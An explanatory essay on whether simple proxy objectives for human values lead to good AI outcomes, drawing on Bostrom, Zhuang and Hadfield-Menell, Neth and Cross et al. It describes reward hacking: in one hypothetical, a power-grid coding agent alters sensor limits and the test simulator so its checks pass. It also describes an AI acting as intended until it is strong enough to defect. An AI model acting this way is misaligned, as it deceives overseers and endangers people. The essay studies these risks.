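# How likely is a simple proxy for human values to give good outcomes from AI, and can the odds be improved?

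## What is a crude measure, and what counts as success?

A crude measure is a simple objective or restriction that designers give an AI in place of a full account of human values. "Maximize approval ratings" is one example, and a short list of forbidden acts is another. Designers use crude measures because nobody can write human values down in full. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm, have long asked whether a crude measure is good enough and how anyone could tell in advance.

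The usual example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers tell a very capable AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. John Danaher's 2014 commentary for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, explains that jokes are a laborious way to get smiles and that paralysing everyone's face into a fixed smile is a quick one. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the efficient plan is to stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, the AI can put electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Each plan satisfies the instruction without giving people what the programmers had in mind.

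Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation: an AI meets a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A solution can be unforeseen without being perverse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that much of the appeal of advanced AI is that a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But a system that is free to choose its method could also make people smile by paralysing their faces.

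Perverse instantiation is one part of what Bostrom named the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, 2016). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014) summarizes how Bostrom divides the problem. A sponsor has to get a developer to carry out the sponsor's wishes, which is an ordinary management problem, and the developer has to get the AI to carry out the developer's wishes, which is a new one. Bostrom sorts the remedies into limits on what the AI can do and choices about what it aims at. "Control" here covers both.

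An obvious objection, which Grace records in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), is that a system that smart would surely know what the programmers meant. Bostrom answers that it would know, but that this wouldn't help, because its goal is smiles and not whatever the programmers meant by smiles. Danaher notes Richard Loosemore's complaint that this argument assumes one particular style of AI. The complaint has become stronger since then. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models show consistently good moral understanding and readily explain what is wrong with a grotesquely literal plan.

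So the smile story poorly predicts how a chatbot will read a request. It better describes training, where an algorithm adjusts a model toward higher scores, whatever the designer meant the score to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which systems trained with feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them, but were correct no more often.

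### Broken systems and misdirected ones

Most faulty machines just don't work. Grace uses a GPS unit to show why some faults are worse. A unit with its wires connected wrongly will probably do nothing, but a working unit given the wrong address will guide its user efficiently to the wrong place. The effect of an error depends on the level at which it occurs, and an error in an AI's objective is like the wrong address.

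Marklund and colleagues sharpen the contrast with two examples of a robot that has no information about what people want. A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained, randomly initialized neural network is harmless, because it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a score assigned to its camera images by a random network is dangerous, because it would do everything in its power to reach high-scoring images, and those may look nothing like the world as we know it.

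They also give a more practical hypothetical case, in which a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle to get any code change accepted. But suppose it is very capable and its objective rewards few outages and passing scores on periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Reported outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The agent is reward hacking, which means scoring high on an objective in a way its designers did not intend.

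Bostrom calls the worst cases malignant failures, which the wiki entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as failures that result in an existential catastrophe. Such a failure requires a great deal of success, since somebody must first build an extraordinarily competent system, and it allows no second try. This makes the odds hard to estimate from experience. Designers can learn something from the many harmless failures, but most of these come from systems too weak to cause an existential catastrophe.

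### True utility and its stand-ins

True utility is how good an outcome is by the human values in question, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is the measurable or learnable objective used in its place. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as how happy people are or how much beauty there is, and treats true utility as a function of all of them. This function can be as complicated as one likes and can include fairness and justice. Proxies differ from true utility in three ways.

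A proxy can leave things out. A step counter, for example, records only one of the many factors that affect health. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated epidemic in which an AI sets the level of social distancing. The true objective balances public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy omits political cost.

A proxy can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Someone choosing a flat might give rent, size and commute ten points each, even though a long commute would make the place unbearable. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the true objective is short commutes with little acceleration (a stand-in for lower carbon emissions), and one proxy penalizes acceleration too lightly.

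A proxy can also be something that people do not value in itself but that tends to go with what they do value. Good papers often collect citations, for example, though nobody thinks the citations make them good. One proxy in the traffic simulation is average speed, used in place of average commute time. Engineers of real recommender systems cannot easily measure users' well-being, so they rely on clicks or viewing time.

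Each type of error needs a different repair. An omitted feature has to be measured, wrong weights require better knowledge of what people would trade for what, and relying on a correlation requires some reason to think it will hold when a system optimizes the proxy. Errors of the same type can still do different amounts of harm. In the traffic simulation, penalizing lane changes too lightly lowered the true objective, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not.

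Many proxies in current use are reward models, which score an AI's outputs. To build one, developers train a neural network to predict which of two outputs people will choose, then derive a score from its predictions. A reward model can have all three defects at once, and nobody can find them by reading the network, as they could with a written formula.

Optimization strength also matters. It is how far a system searches for and brings about outcomes that score high on its objective. Pan and colleagues count four things toward it: model size, training time, the precision of a system's actions and the quality of its observations.

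### Success by which standard?

People who say that a crude measure "would work" may mean that it leaves the world better than the status quo, that it avoids catastrophe, or that it comes close to the best achievable result. A small example from Neth shows how much these standards differ.

True utility is the sum of two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20 and neither feature is negative. In the best feasible state, both features are about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

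Neth leaves the route open. Suppose the optimizer first raises happiness as far as it can without touching beauty, and only then trades beauty away. From two different starting points, true utility goes as follows:

| Start (*x*, *y*) | At the start | Just before beauty begins to fall | At the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), the proxy improves the world for a while but eventually leaves it clearly worse than it started. From (2, 2), the same proxy leads to the same final state, which is a slight improvement because the starting state was worse. Both runs end about 2.4 below the best state's utility of 6.64, a shortfall Neth calls ideal proxy loss. Neth calls the shortfall from the starting state actual proxy loss, which is 1.75 in the first run and −0.25, a gain, in the second. If catastrophe means a true utility below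 3, both runs avoid it.

The threshold for catastrophe is partly a matter of choice, and Marklund and colleagues allow any value between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI, which they equate with the best average result a policy could achieve with no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. The lower baseline is slightly above the average result a capable agent achieves when it maximizes an objective unrelated to those wishes. They prove conditions under which a capable enough maximizer falls below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average over possible outcomes, a system can clear it and still carry some chance of disaster.

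Some proposals aim only at the low standard. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis, a critic of Bostrom, suggested picking a set of admirable dead people and forbidding the AI to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. Davis claimed only that an AI that kept to the rule would not exterminate or enslave us. When Grace put the idea to the reading group in *Superintelligence 20* (2015), one commenter expected it to lose at least nine tenths of the value a better-guided AI could produce. That objection is mainly about falling short of the best outcome, though the same commenter would not have been surprised by a hellish one. Another doubted that the rule would meet even the low standard, because if the programmers identify the admirable people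 by pointing to certain books, the AI could rewrite the books.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sets a standard that rises with the system's abilities. In *The steering problem*, on Arbital, he says the program should be as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. His example is an AI that runs an academic conference. It may be impossible to write down exactly what makes a conference good, and maximizing satisfaction on a quick survey produces a conference designed to score well on the survey. An AI that imitates successful organizers can never do better than they do. Imitation might therefore roughly preserve the status quo but still fall further short of Christiano's standard as the AI's abilities outgrow the organizers'.

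A proxy that works acceptably with a less capable model can also fail with a more capable one. When Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed, small models learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average commute time, because the stopped car made no progress.

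The claim that a crude measure has a 70 percent chance of working is incomplete unless it states a threshold for success, the system's level of capability and a period. A complete claim might be, for example, that a system no more capable than its human operators, maximizing approval ratings for ten years, has a 70 percent chance of leaving things no worse than they are today. The decision to deploy the system would also depend on how bad the failures would be.

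### The objective in training and the goal learned

All of this assumes that the AI pursues the measure its designers chose, which training does not guarantee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where the AI draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In its example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. The right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to pick that position. The reward was correct for every training question, so a more accurate proxy would not have prevented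 this.

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training is ambiguous between two objectives if both make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation. Training may then produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective once situations change. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris list rival predictions about a powerful AI's motivations: a drive for reward itself, a set of habits tied to particular contexts, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these could produce behavior that scores well in training.

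People disagree about how much this matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that no known case of misgeneralization is nearly as severe as arguments for catastrophe require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. That is a fair point about severity. The paper's evidence that models can explain right and wrong is weaker support, because a model that can state the intended goal may still follow a different one in new situations.

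An estimate therefore needs both the probability that pursuing the measure leads to a good outcome and the probability that the trained system pursues the measure at all. If the measure is poor enough, a system that learned to pursue something else in training might do better.

### Three questions to keep apart

How likely a measure is to work depends on the measure, the system and the world, but how well anyone can know that likelihood also depends on who is judging. Grace raised this second issue in a 2014 post listing projects for the reading group, asking in what circumstances someone could be confident that the goals they have given an AI "do not permit perverse instantiations", but did not answer the question there.

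The smile example suggests why it is hard. Each amended instruction looks sound until someone thinks of the next bad plan, and Danaher notes that there may be plans no human can think of yet. If people look for a bad plan and find none, that is only weak evidence that a system that searches more widely won't find one. Watching the system's behavior may not help much either, since Bostrom argues that an AI could act as its programmers intended until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Designers also can't simply hand the checking to a second automated measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that "safe" and "aligned" are hard to define, and that approximations of them will almost certainly be open to reward hacking too.

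A third question is what would raise the chance of a good outcome, and it can be answered even when the other two can't. Developers already keep language models close to their original behavior during reward training, or stop the training early. Either step might raise the chance from 20 percent to 40, or from 90 to 95, and a developer could have good reason to take it without knowing which.

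## When does maximizing a simple proxy make things worse?

In the example of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness alone did harm from one starting point and a little good from another. The example is a small case of a general model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) to find out when an incomplete objective does people more harm than good.

In the model, people want more of every feature of the world. Every feature uses up resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a limit. Each feature has a minimum possible level. The proxy omits at least one feature. An AI starts from the present state and moves the world through feasible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as is feasible. The designers know nothing else about the route it takes.

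Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so in the model the squares of the four features can add up to no more than 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to, the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement. In the simulation, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens when the system maximizes any other pair of features.

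If no feature can go below zero, the best feasible state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20, while maximizing the proxy gives about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

### Why every omitted feature falls to its minimum

The model's first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest allowed value in that state. The proof is short and can be followed with just two example features, happiness and beauty.

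A state with the most happiness possible has no beauty left in it. If some beauty remained, the AI could give up a little of it without changing the proxy score, which doesn't depend on beauty. This would free resources, because every feature uses some, and the AI could use them to produce more happiness. Resource requirements change continuously, so freeing even a tiny amount would allow some increase in happiness. The proxy score would then rise, so the original state couldn't have had the most happiness possible.

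The proof doesn't limit how bad the trade can be. The resource limit in the example is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. A state with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty uses all of it, since 16 + 4 = 20. Removing both units of beauty cuts the beauty term from 4 to 1, which leaves 19 for happiness and raises it to about 4.25. The AI gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness because only happiness counts toward its score.

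The proof also doesn't use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem covers proxies that people don't value in themselves. Suppose a university department cares only about the quality of its research but maximizes the number of papers. Quality and number may rise together in ordinary years, but both take researchers' time, so a department that maximizes the number ends up with the lowest possible quality. In Neth's version, maximizing papers helps at first, but later the department floods journals with variations on the same paper.

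### When the fall does harm

Driving a feature that the proxy omits to its minimum isn't always a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example. Two features, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5. True utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y* alone. If neither feature can go below zero, the AI gives up all of *x* and ends at (0, 5), where true utility is 10, the highest feasible value. Each unit of *x* given up allows one more unit of *y*, which people value twice as much, so they would want the AI to make every one of these trades.

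Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any chosen level of true utility, the states that fit the resource limit and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, even when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, changing the world further and further in one direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or push true utility below the chosen level. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, which would use up all the resources, so a total of at least 4 requires each feature to be at least about −0.32. The harmless example fails the condition because, without lower bounds, the AI could keep swapping *x* for *y* forever and true utility would keep rising.

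Under compactness, maximizing a proxy that omits any feature will eventually push true utility to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, if increasing a feature by one unit always takes at least some fixed minimum of resources, and if the utility gained per unit of resources spent on a feature shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

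One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem applies only if lower bounds are low enough, and real lower bounds may not be. The table below varies the lower bound on beauty and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Lowest possible beauty | Proxy's maximum (*x*, *y*) | True utility there | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
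| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −5 | (4.32, −5) | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |

Compactness ignores lower bounds, so it holds in all four rows, but the proxy does harm in only some of them. A world that starts at (3, 3) gets worse once beauty can fall below 2, while one that starts at (2, 2) gets worse only once beauty can fall below about −0.26.

The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. If utility can't go below zero, for example, then every feasible state has a utility of at least zero. Those states include ones with arbitrarily low beauty, so the set of them isn't bounded. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he replaces the total *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks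 all states exactly as before, so the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and maximizing happiness still leads to the corner with no beauty, even though compactness no longer holds.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that take the real lower bounds into account.

Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it can't then produce one of the best states. In the original example, where beauty can fall to zero, the best state has 3.32 units of beauty, so the condition holds. It holds for any starting point, including (2, 2), so it proves only that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome.

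Actual Balance adds a comparison with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's state. The proxy's maximum must then be worse than today's state. The condition holds starting from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails starting from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

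Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, the best settlement would not leave every party outside the proxy with nothing. For Actual Balance he appeals to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why it is there. The world may be far from ideal, but there is some reason for the way it is, and people who can't measure everything that matters shouldn't change it radically.

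Actual Balance is more convincing for some features than for others, because it requires that nothing a very capable AI could do with the freed resources would make up for the loss of the feature. That is easy to accept for people's freedom, but hard to accept for the elegance of scientific prose when the proxy is the number of diseases cured. In the theorem, however, all the omitted features fall together, so harm doesn't depend on any one of them being irreplaceable. It is enough that no feasible state with all of them at their lower bounds is as good as today, which becomes easier to believe as the list gets longer.

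Actual Balance also depends only on how states rank, so someone who can't put numbers on outcomes can still form a view about whether it holds. Compressing utilities into the range between 0 and 1 doesn't affect it.

### How large the loss is

Proxy loss can be measured from the best feasible state (ideal loss) or from today's state (actual loss), and both measures require numerical utilities. Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss. If several states tie for the highest proxy score, their true utilities may differ, and Neth suggests using the worst of them.

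Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether a better objective is worth pursuing. People should find and maximize true utility as long as doing so means sacrificing no more than the ideal loss. In the example, that loss is about 2.4, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units of utility to take beauty into account, whether the starting point is (2, 2) or (3, 3).

The choice of scale affects the size of a loss but not whether it is a loss. In the run from (3, 3), value falls from 6 to 4.25 on the original scale, but only from about 0.998 to 0.986 on the squeezed scale, which looks trivial. Weighing a possible loss against a possible gain therefore requires deciding how much worse one outcome is than another, not just ranking them.

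### From the long run to a real system

All of these theorems describe where optimization ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. From (3, 3) the AI might first raise happiness without reducing beauty, or it might begin by destroying beauty for almost no gain in happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers who prepare for the worst route cannot guarantee any gain, and so should switch the AI off immediately. If the AI wastes no resources, a well-chosen proxy does raise true utility near the starting state, but how far from that state this holds depends on the case. Neth concedes that results about the short run would need stronger assumptions, though he thinks it foolish to hope that we will all be dead before the proxy fails.

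A real system may never come close to maximizing its proxy, because it isn't capable enough or because its developers stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that it is still unclear whether disasters like those in this model would be easy to avoid. The model also assumes that a single optimizer controls everything that changes. In practice, people and outside events may stop an AI from driving a feature to its minimum, but Neth considers it unwise to rely on that.

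The basic model also contains no probabilities. Neth shows that the results carry over if we read each feature as an expected value. But true utility then depends only on those expected values, so the model can't represent a preference about which features occur together.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) contains a less extreme model. An AI divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what its designers really want, which it has absorbed to some degree. If the evaluation leaves out an aspect, only the second influence leads the AI to work on it, so it gets less effort than it should, though not necessarily none. This result compares the AI's division of effort with the ideal one, so it resembles Minimal Balance and doesn't show that anyone is worse off than before.

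Giving a neglected value even a small weight can matter a great deal. Suppose the AI in Neth's example maximizes happiness plus a quarter of beauty. It ends at (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as the start at (3, 3). With a weight of one half, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth more, at 6.47. Starting from (3, 3), the proxy does harm only if it gives beauty less than a quarter of its real weight.

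That tolerance depends on the particular numbers, so we can't count on it elsewhere. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every feature but trade them off wrongly. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and some objectives that reward both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't establish how often training would produce one.

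### Four questions for a real proposal

The theorems are most useful for deciding what to ask about a particular crude measure: what it omits, whether the omitted features compete with the ones it includes, how low the omitted ones can fall, and how good things are at the start. The power-grid agent, whose objective was few outages and good scores on simulation tests, shows how the answers combine.

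Its objective omits the safety margin that keeps a local fault from becoming a catastrophic blackout. Wang and Huang offer a procedure for finding such gaps. Developers list the aspects of quality that matter, estimate how much people value each one, calculate how strongly the reward model responds to each, and look for mismatches. If they can't inspect the reward model, they can make small changes to outputs and see how the score changes. This works well for the listed aspects, but no list is complete, so an estimate should leave room for omissions nobody has thought of.

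The model's proof assumes that omitted features compete with the proxy, so that losing some of one feature frees resources for another. In a real case, this has to be established. Economists studied the question long before AI safety researchers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider paying teachers by their students' test scores when nobody can measure how well they teach creative thinking. If the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's effort, rewarding scores draws effort away from creative thinking. If doing one makes the other easier, the case for rewarding scores is stronger.

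In one of their models, a homeowner can measure a contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care, and the job is worthless without care. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. This works because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which a designer can't assume of an AI.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the lesson to machines with the example of a robot sent to get coffee. This is at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming the people in the break room, though the designer thinks of it as one. The tasks compete if the quickest path to the coffee runs through the people. However, Wang and Huang note that effort spent on reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so pursuing a measured aspect sometimes improves an unmeasured one. They expect this to reduce the distortion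 but not remove it, as long as some unmeasured aspects are only loosely tied to the measured ones. In the power grid the conflict is direct, because the shutdowns that protect the safety margin count as outages.

The lower bound matters as much as the conflict. A recommender system that shows people dull videos does limited damage because they can close the app, but a grid without a safety margin can collapse. A law or a hard technical limit can also set a lower bound. In the table above, a lower bound of 2 on beauty is enough to prevent any loss from (3, 3). Such a limit helps only if someone can tell when the AI breaches it and the AI can't get around it. Beauty was left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, which would also make a limit on it hard to enforce.

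Whether maximizing a proxy makes things worse depends partly on how good things were before the AI acted. An objective that would damage a power grid that already runs well might improve one that fails every week, because the failing grid has less to lose. The model treats the starting point as fixed, but real conditions can decline on their own. If the grid would have deteriorated anyway, the result should be compared with what would have happened without the AI.

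Someone might answer these questions with odds, giving an 80 percent chance that Actual Balance holds for a proposal and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the system pursues the proxy far enough for the loss to appear. The chance of harm by this route would then be 40 percent. The overall chance could be higher, since a proxy can also do damage early on or when Actual Balance fails. The 50 percent figure is much harder to defend than the 80 percent, because it depends on how fast true utility falls as optimization gets stronger, which the theorems don't specify.

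## How close to human values must a proxy be?

The theorems about happiness and beauty cover proxies that leave something out. A reward model trained on millions of human judgments may leave out very little but still get many things slightly wrong. People in AI safety have argued since at least 2009 about whether such errors are enough to ruin the outcome.

### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals closely inherited from human morality shape it. One of his examples is a mind that has almost all human values but not a dislike of boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and finding love but doesn't care whether it does either, so it produces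 the feelings directly. A third, if such a mind is possible, makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries.

Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. Even a very intelligent one need not get tired of repetition, he says, because the human taste for novelty is a quirk of evolution.

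His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. How much is lost by leaving out one value depends on how values combine. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses the possibility that value is a product of factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each running from 0 to 1. If value is their average, a future that scores 0 on one factor and 1 on the rest is worth 0.9. If value is their product, the same future is worth 0, and a future that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth only about 0.35.

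Critics have noticed that Yudkowsky's examples all leave out a value completely, as people do when they write lists by hand. Someone describing a good meal might forget to say that it mustn't be poisonous. A model trained on a million restaurant reviews would probably include that requirement, though it might give salt too much weight. If learned proxies mostly misweight values rather than omit them, the examples are weak evidence about those proxies.

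The examples also assume that an AI gains control once and keeps it. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from what people want, but laws and public pressure repeatedly correct them. If AI systems gained influence gradually, the result would depend on how fast they moved outcomes away from what people want and how fast people could correct this, and the fragility argument includes no estimate of either speed.

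Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, grants in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) that a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals would be dangerous even if its motivations had only minor flaws. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build such a system, and he is less worried than Yudkowsky about AIs of intermediate ability. This is a good reply to the claim that all imperfect AI ends in disaster. It offers less support for a proposal to choose a crude measure and maximize it, because that is the kind of system Carlsmith would avoid.

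Fragility also depends on whose values are used to judge the outcome. Yudkowsky's usual example of a worthless future is a universe tiled with paperclips. Paperclips don't suffer, so someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have little objection to that future.

### Recognizing good outcomes and pursuing them

In another essay by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to get farther from the centre of a building. A genie can grant this by throwing her out of the building. The wish didn't require her to end up alive and unhurt, and a complete wish would need many more conditions.

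Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this problem was proving easier than MIRI had expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person and give its judgment in plain words when asked. He argued that designers could soon use such a model's answers as the value function that nobody had managed to write by hand. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. He thought MIRI had expected difficulty both in specifying human values and in getting an AI to pursue them, and that progress on the first should make people more hopeful overall.

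Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the AI prefers, because human values are complicated and an AI doesn't come to prefer them just by being able to predict them. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI has to want.

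Another reply was that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this makes alignment easier. Defenders of Barnett's view thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning and judge every decision. Some also asked how anyone knows that a language model predicts human preferences without holding them. This is still hard to answer because both can produce the same behavior in every test so far.

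Barnett's argument undercuts the idea that designers can only use short lists of goals. But if they train a second system to maximize a language model's verdicts, the language model becomes a proxy, and its agreement with people on everyday cases is only part of what matters. The second system will search for whatever gets the best verdict, and it may find cases that neither the model nor an average person has ever had to judge.

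### Close on average and close everywhere

Fragility is how much worse the outcome gets when the objective changes a little. It depends partly on how the system pursues the objective. A hard maximizer and a cautious system that asks permission before doing anything irreversible could produce very different outcomes from the same flawed objective. Fragility also depends on how the change is measured, because two objectives can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

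Maximizing a proxy gives a nearly optimal outcome if the proxy's score is close to true utility for every possible outcome. Suppose the score is always within 0.05 of true utility, and the best outcome has a true utility of 0.9. That outcome's proxy score is at least 0.85. The highest proxy score must therefore also be at least 0.85, so the outcome that gets it has a true utility of at least 0.80. In general, the true utility of the outcome with the highest proxy score falls short of the best possible by at most twice the proxy's largest error, however powerful the maximizer is.

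A disaster therefore requires a large error somewhere. Developers can't check every outcome for such an error, so they check a sample and estimate how often the proxy is wrong, or how wrong it is on average. A proxy can do very well on both measures and still be badly wrong about a few outcomes.

The effect of optimizing a proxy also depends on which outputs it overrates, so the size of its largest error is not enough to predict the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small calculation with two proxies whose largest overestimate is the same, 0.9. Average true reward starts at about 0.31 in both cases. The first proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at the start. Optimizing it raises true reward to about 0.67, but true reward then falls to about 0.40 as those outputs become common. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and true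 reward falls from the beginning.

### When a catastrophic proxy can pass the test

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to keep out the worst proxies. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function is similar enough to human values, then let it optimize the world. An optimizer is any process that shifts probability toward the states that score highest on its target function. As the optimizer's power grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states with scores at or near the maximum.

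The agent's value function is catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, unlimited optimization drives expected human value down to the worst level possible in that world. A milder definition only requires human value to end up at or below a chosen level, η.

The simplest case is a world with a finite number of states, |*X*|, where people and the agent each score every state from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if the agent's score differs from the human one in at most a fraction β of the states. If people don't give any state a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass when β is at least 1/|*X*|.

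To prove this, take the true value function and change the worst state's score to 1. The resulting proxy is wrong about only one state, but that state now has the highest score, so every optimizer ends up there. If β is below 1/|*X*|, only the true function passes the test, because even one error is too many.

The example that Cross and colleagues give is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches:

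| Setting of the switches | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

There are four states, so the proxy passes any test that allows a disagreement rate of 1/4. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are more than a million, so a catastrophic proxy could pass even a test that allows only one error in a million.

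If people give some states a perfect score of 1, raising the worst state to 1 only creates a tie, and an optimizer might choose one of the perfect states. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also lower the score of every perfect state. As long as human values distinguish at least three levels, the threshold rises to (number of perfect states + 1)/|*X*|.

A proxy below that threshold can still be unsafe. Suppose going straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9. A catastrophic proxy would then need two errors, so a test with β = 1/4 would exclude it. But a proxy whose only error was to assign the crash a value of 1 would pass the same test, and an optimizer that treated tied states equally would cause a crash half the time. This proxy isn't catastrophic by the definition, because some other optimizer would always let both trains go straight.

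Cross and colleagues require that human and agent scores rarely differ by more than a small tolerance in a random sample of states. In a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy will pass this test for any tolerance and any nonzero limit on how often larger differences occur. They build one by adding a thin spike to the human scoring function at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. The spike can be as narrow as the test requires. If each random check has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the spike, 1,000 checks will miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

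Their third model, the one with the restaurant, is less bleak. Because the agent values every feature that people value, it ends up at a point where no feature can increase without another decreasing. A proxy can therefore reduce human value to η only if one of these points is worth η or less to people.

In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, the worst of these points has about 4.25 units of one feature and none of the other. A proxy that rewards both features, whatever their weights, can't lead to a worse outcome than that. A fully catastrophic result requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

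### From "a bad proxy exists" to "ours is probably bad"

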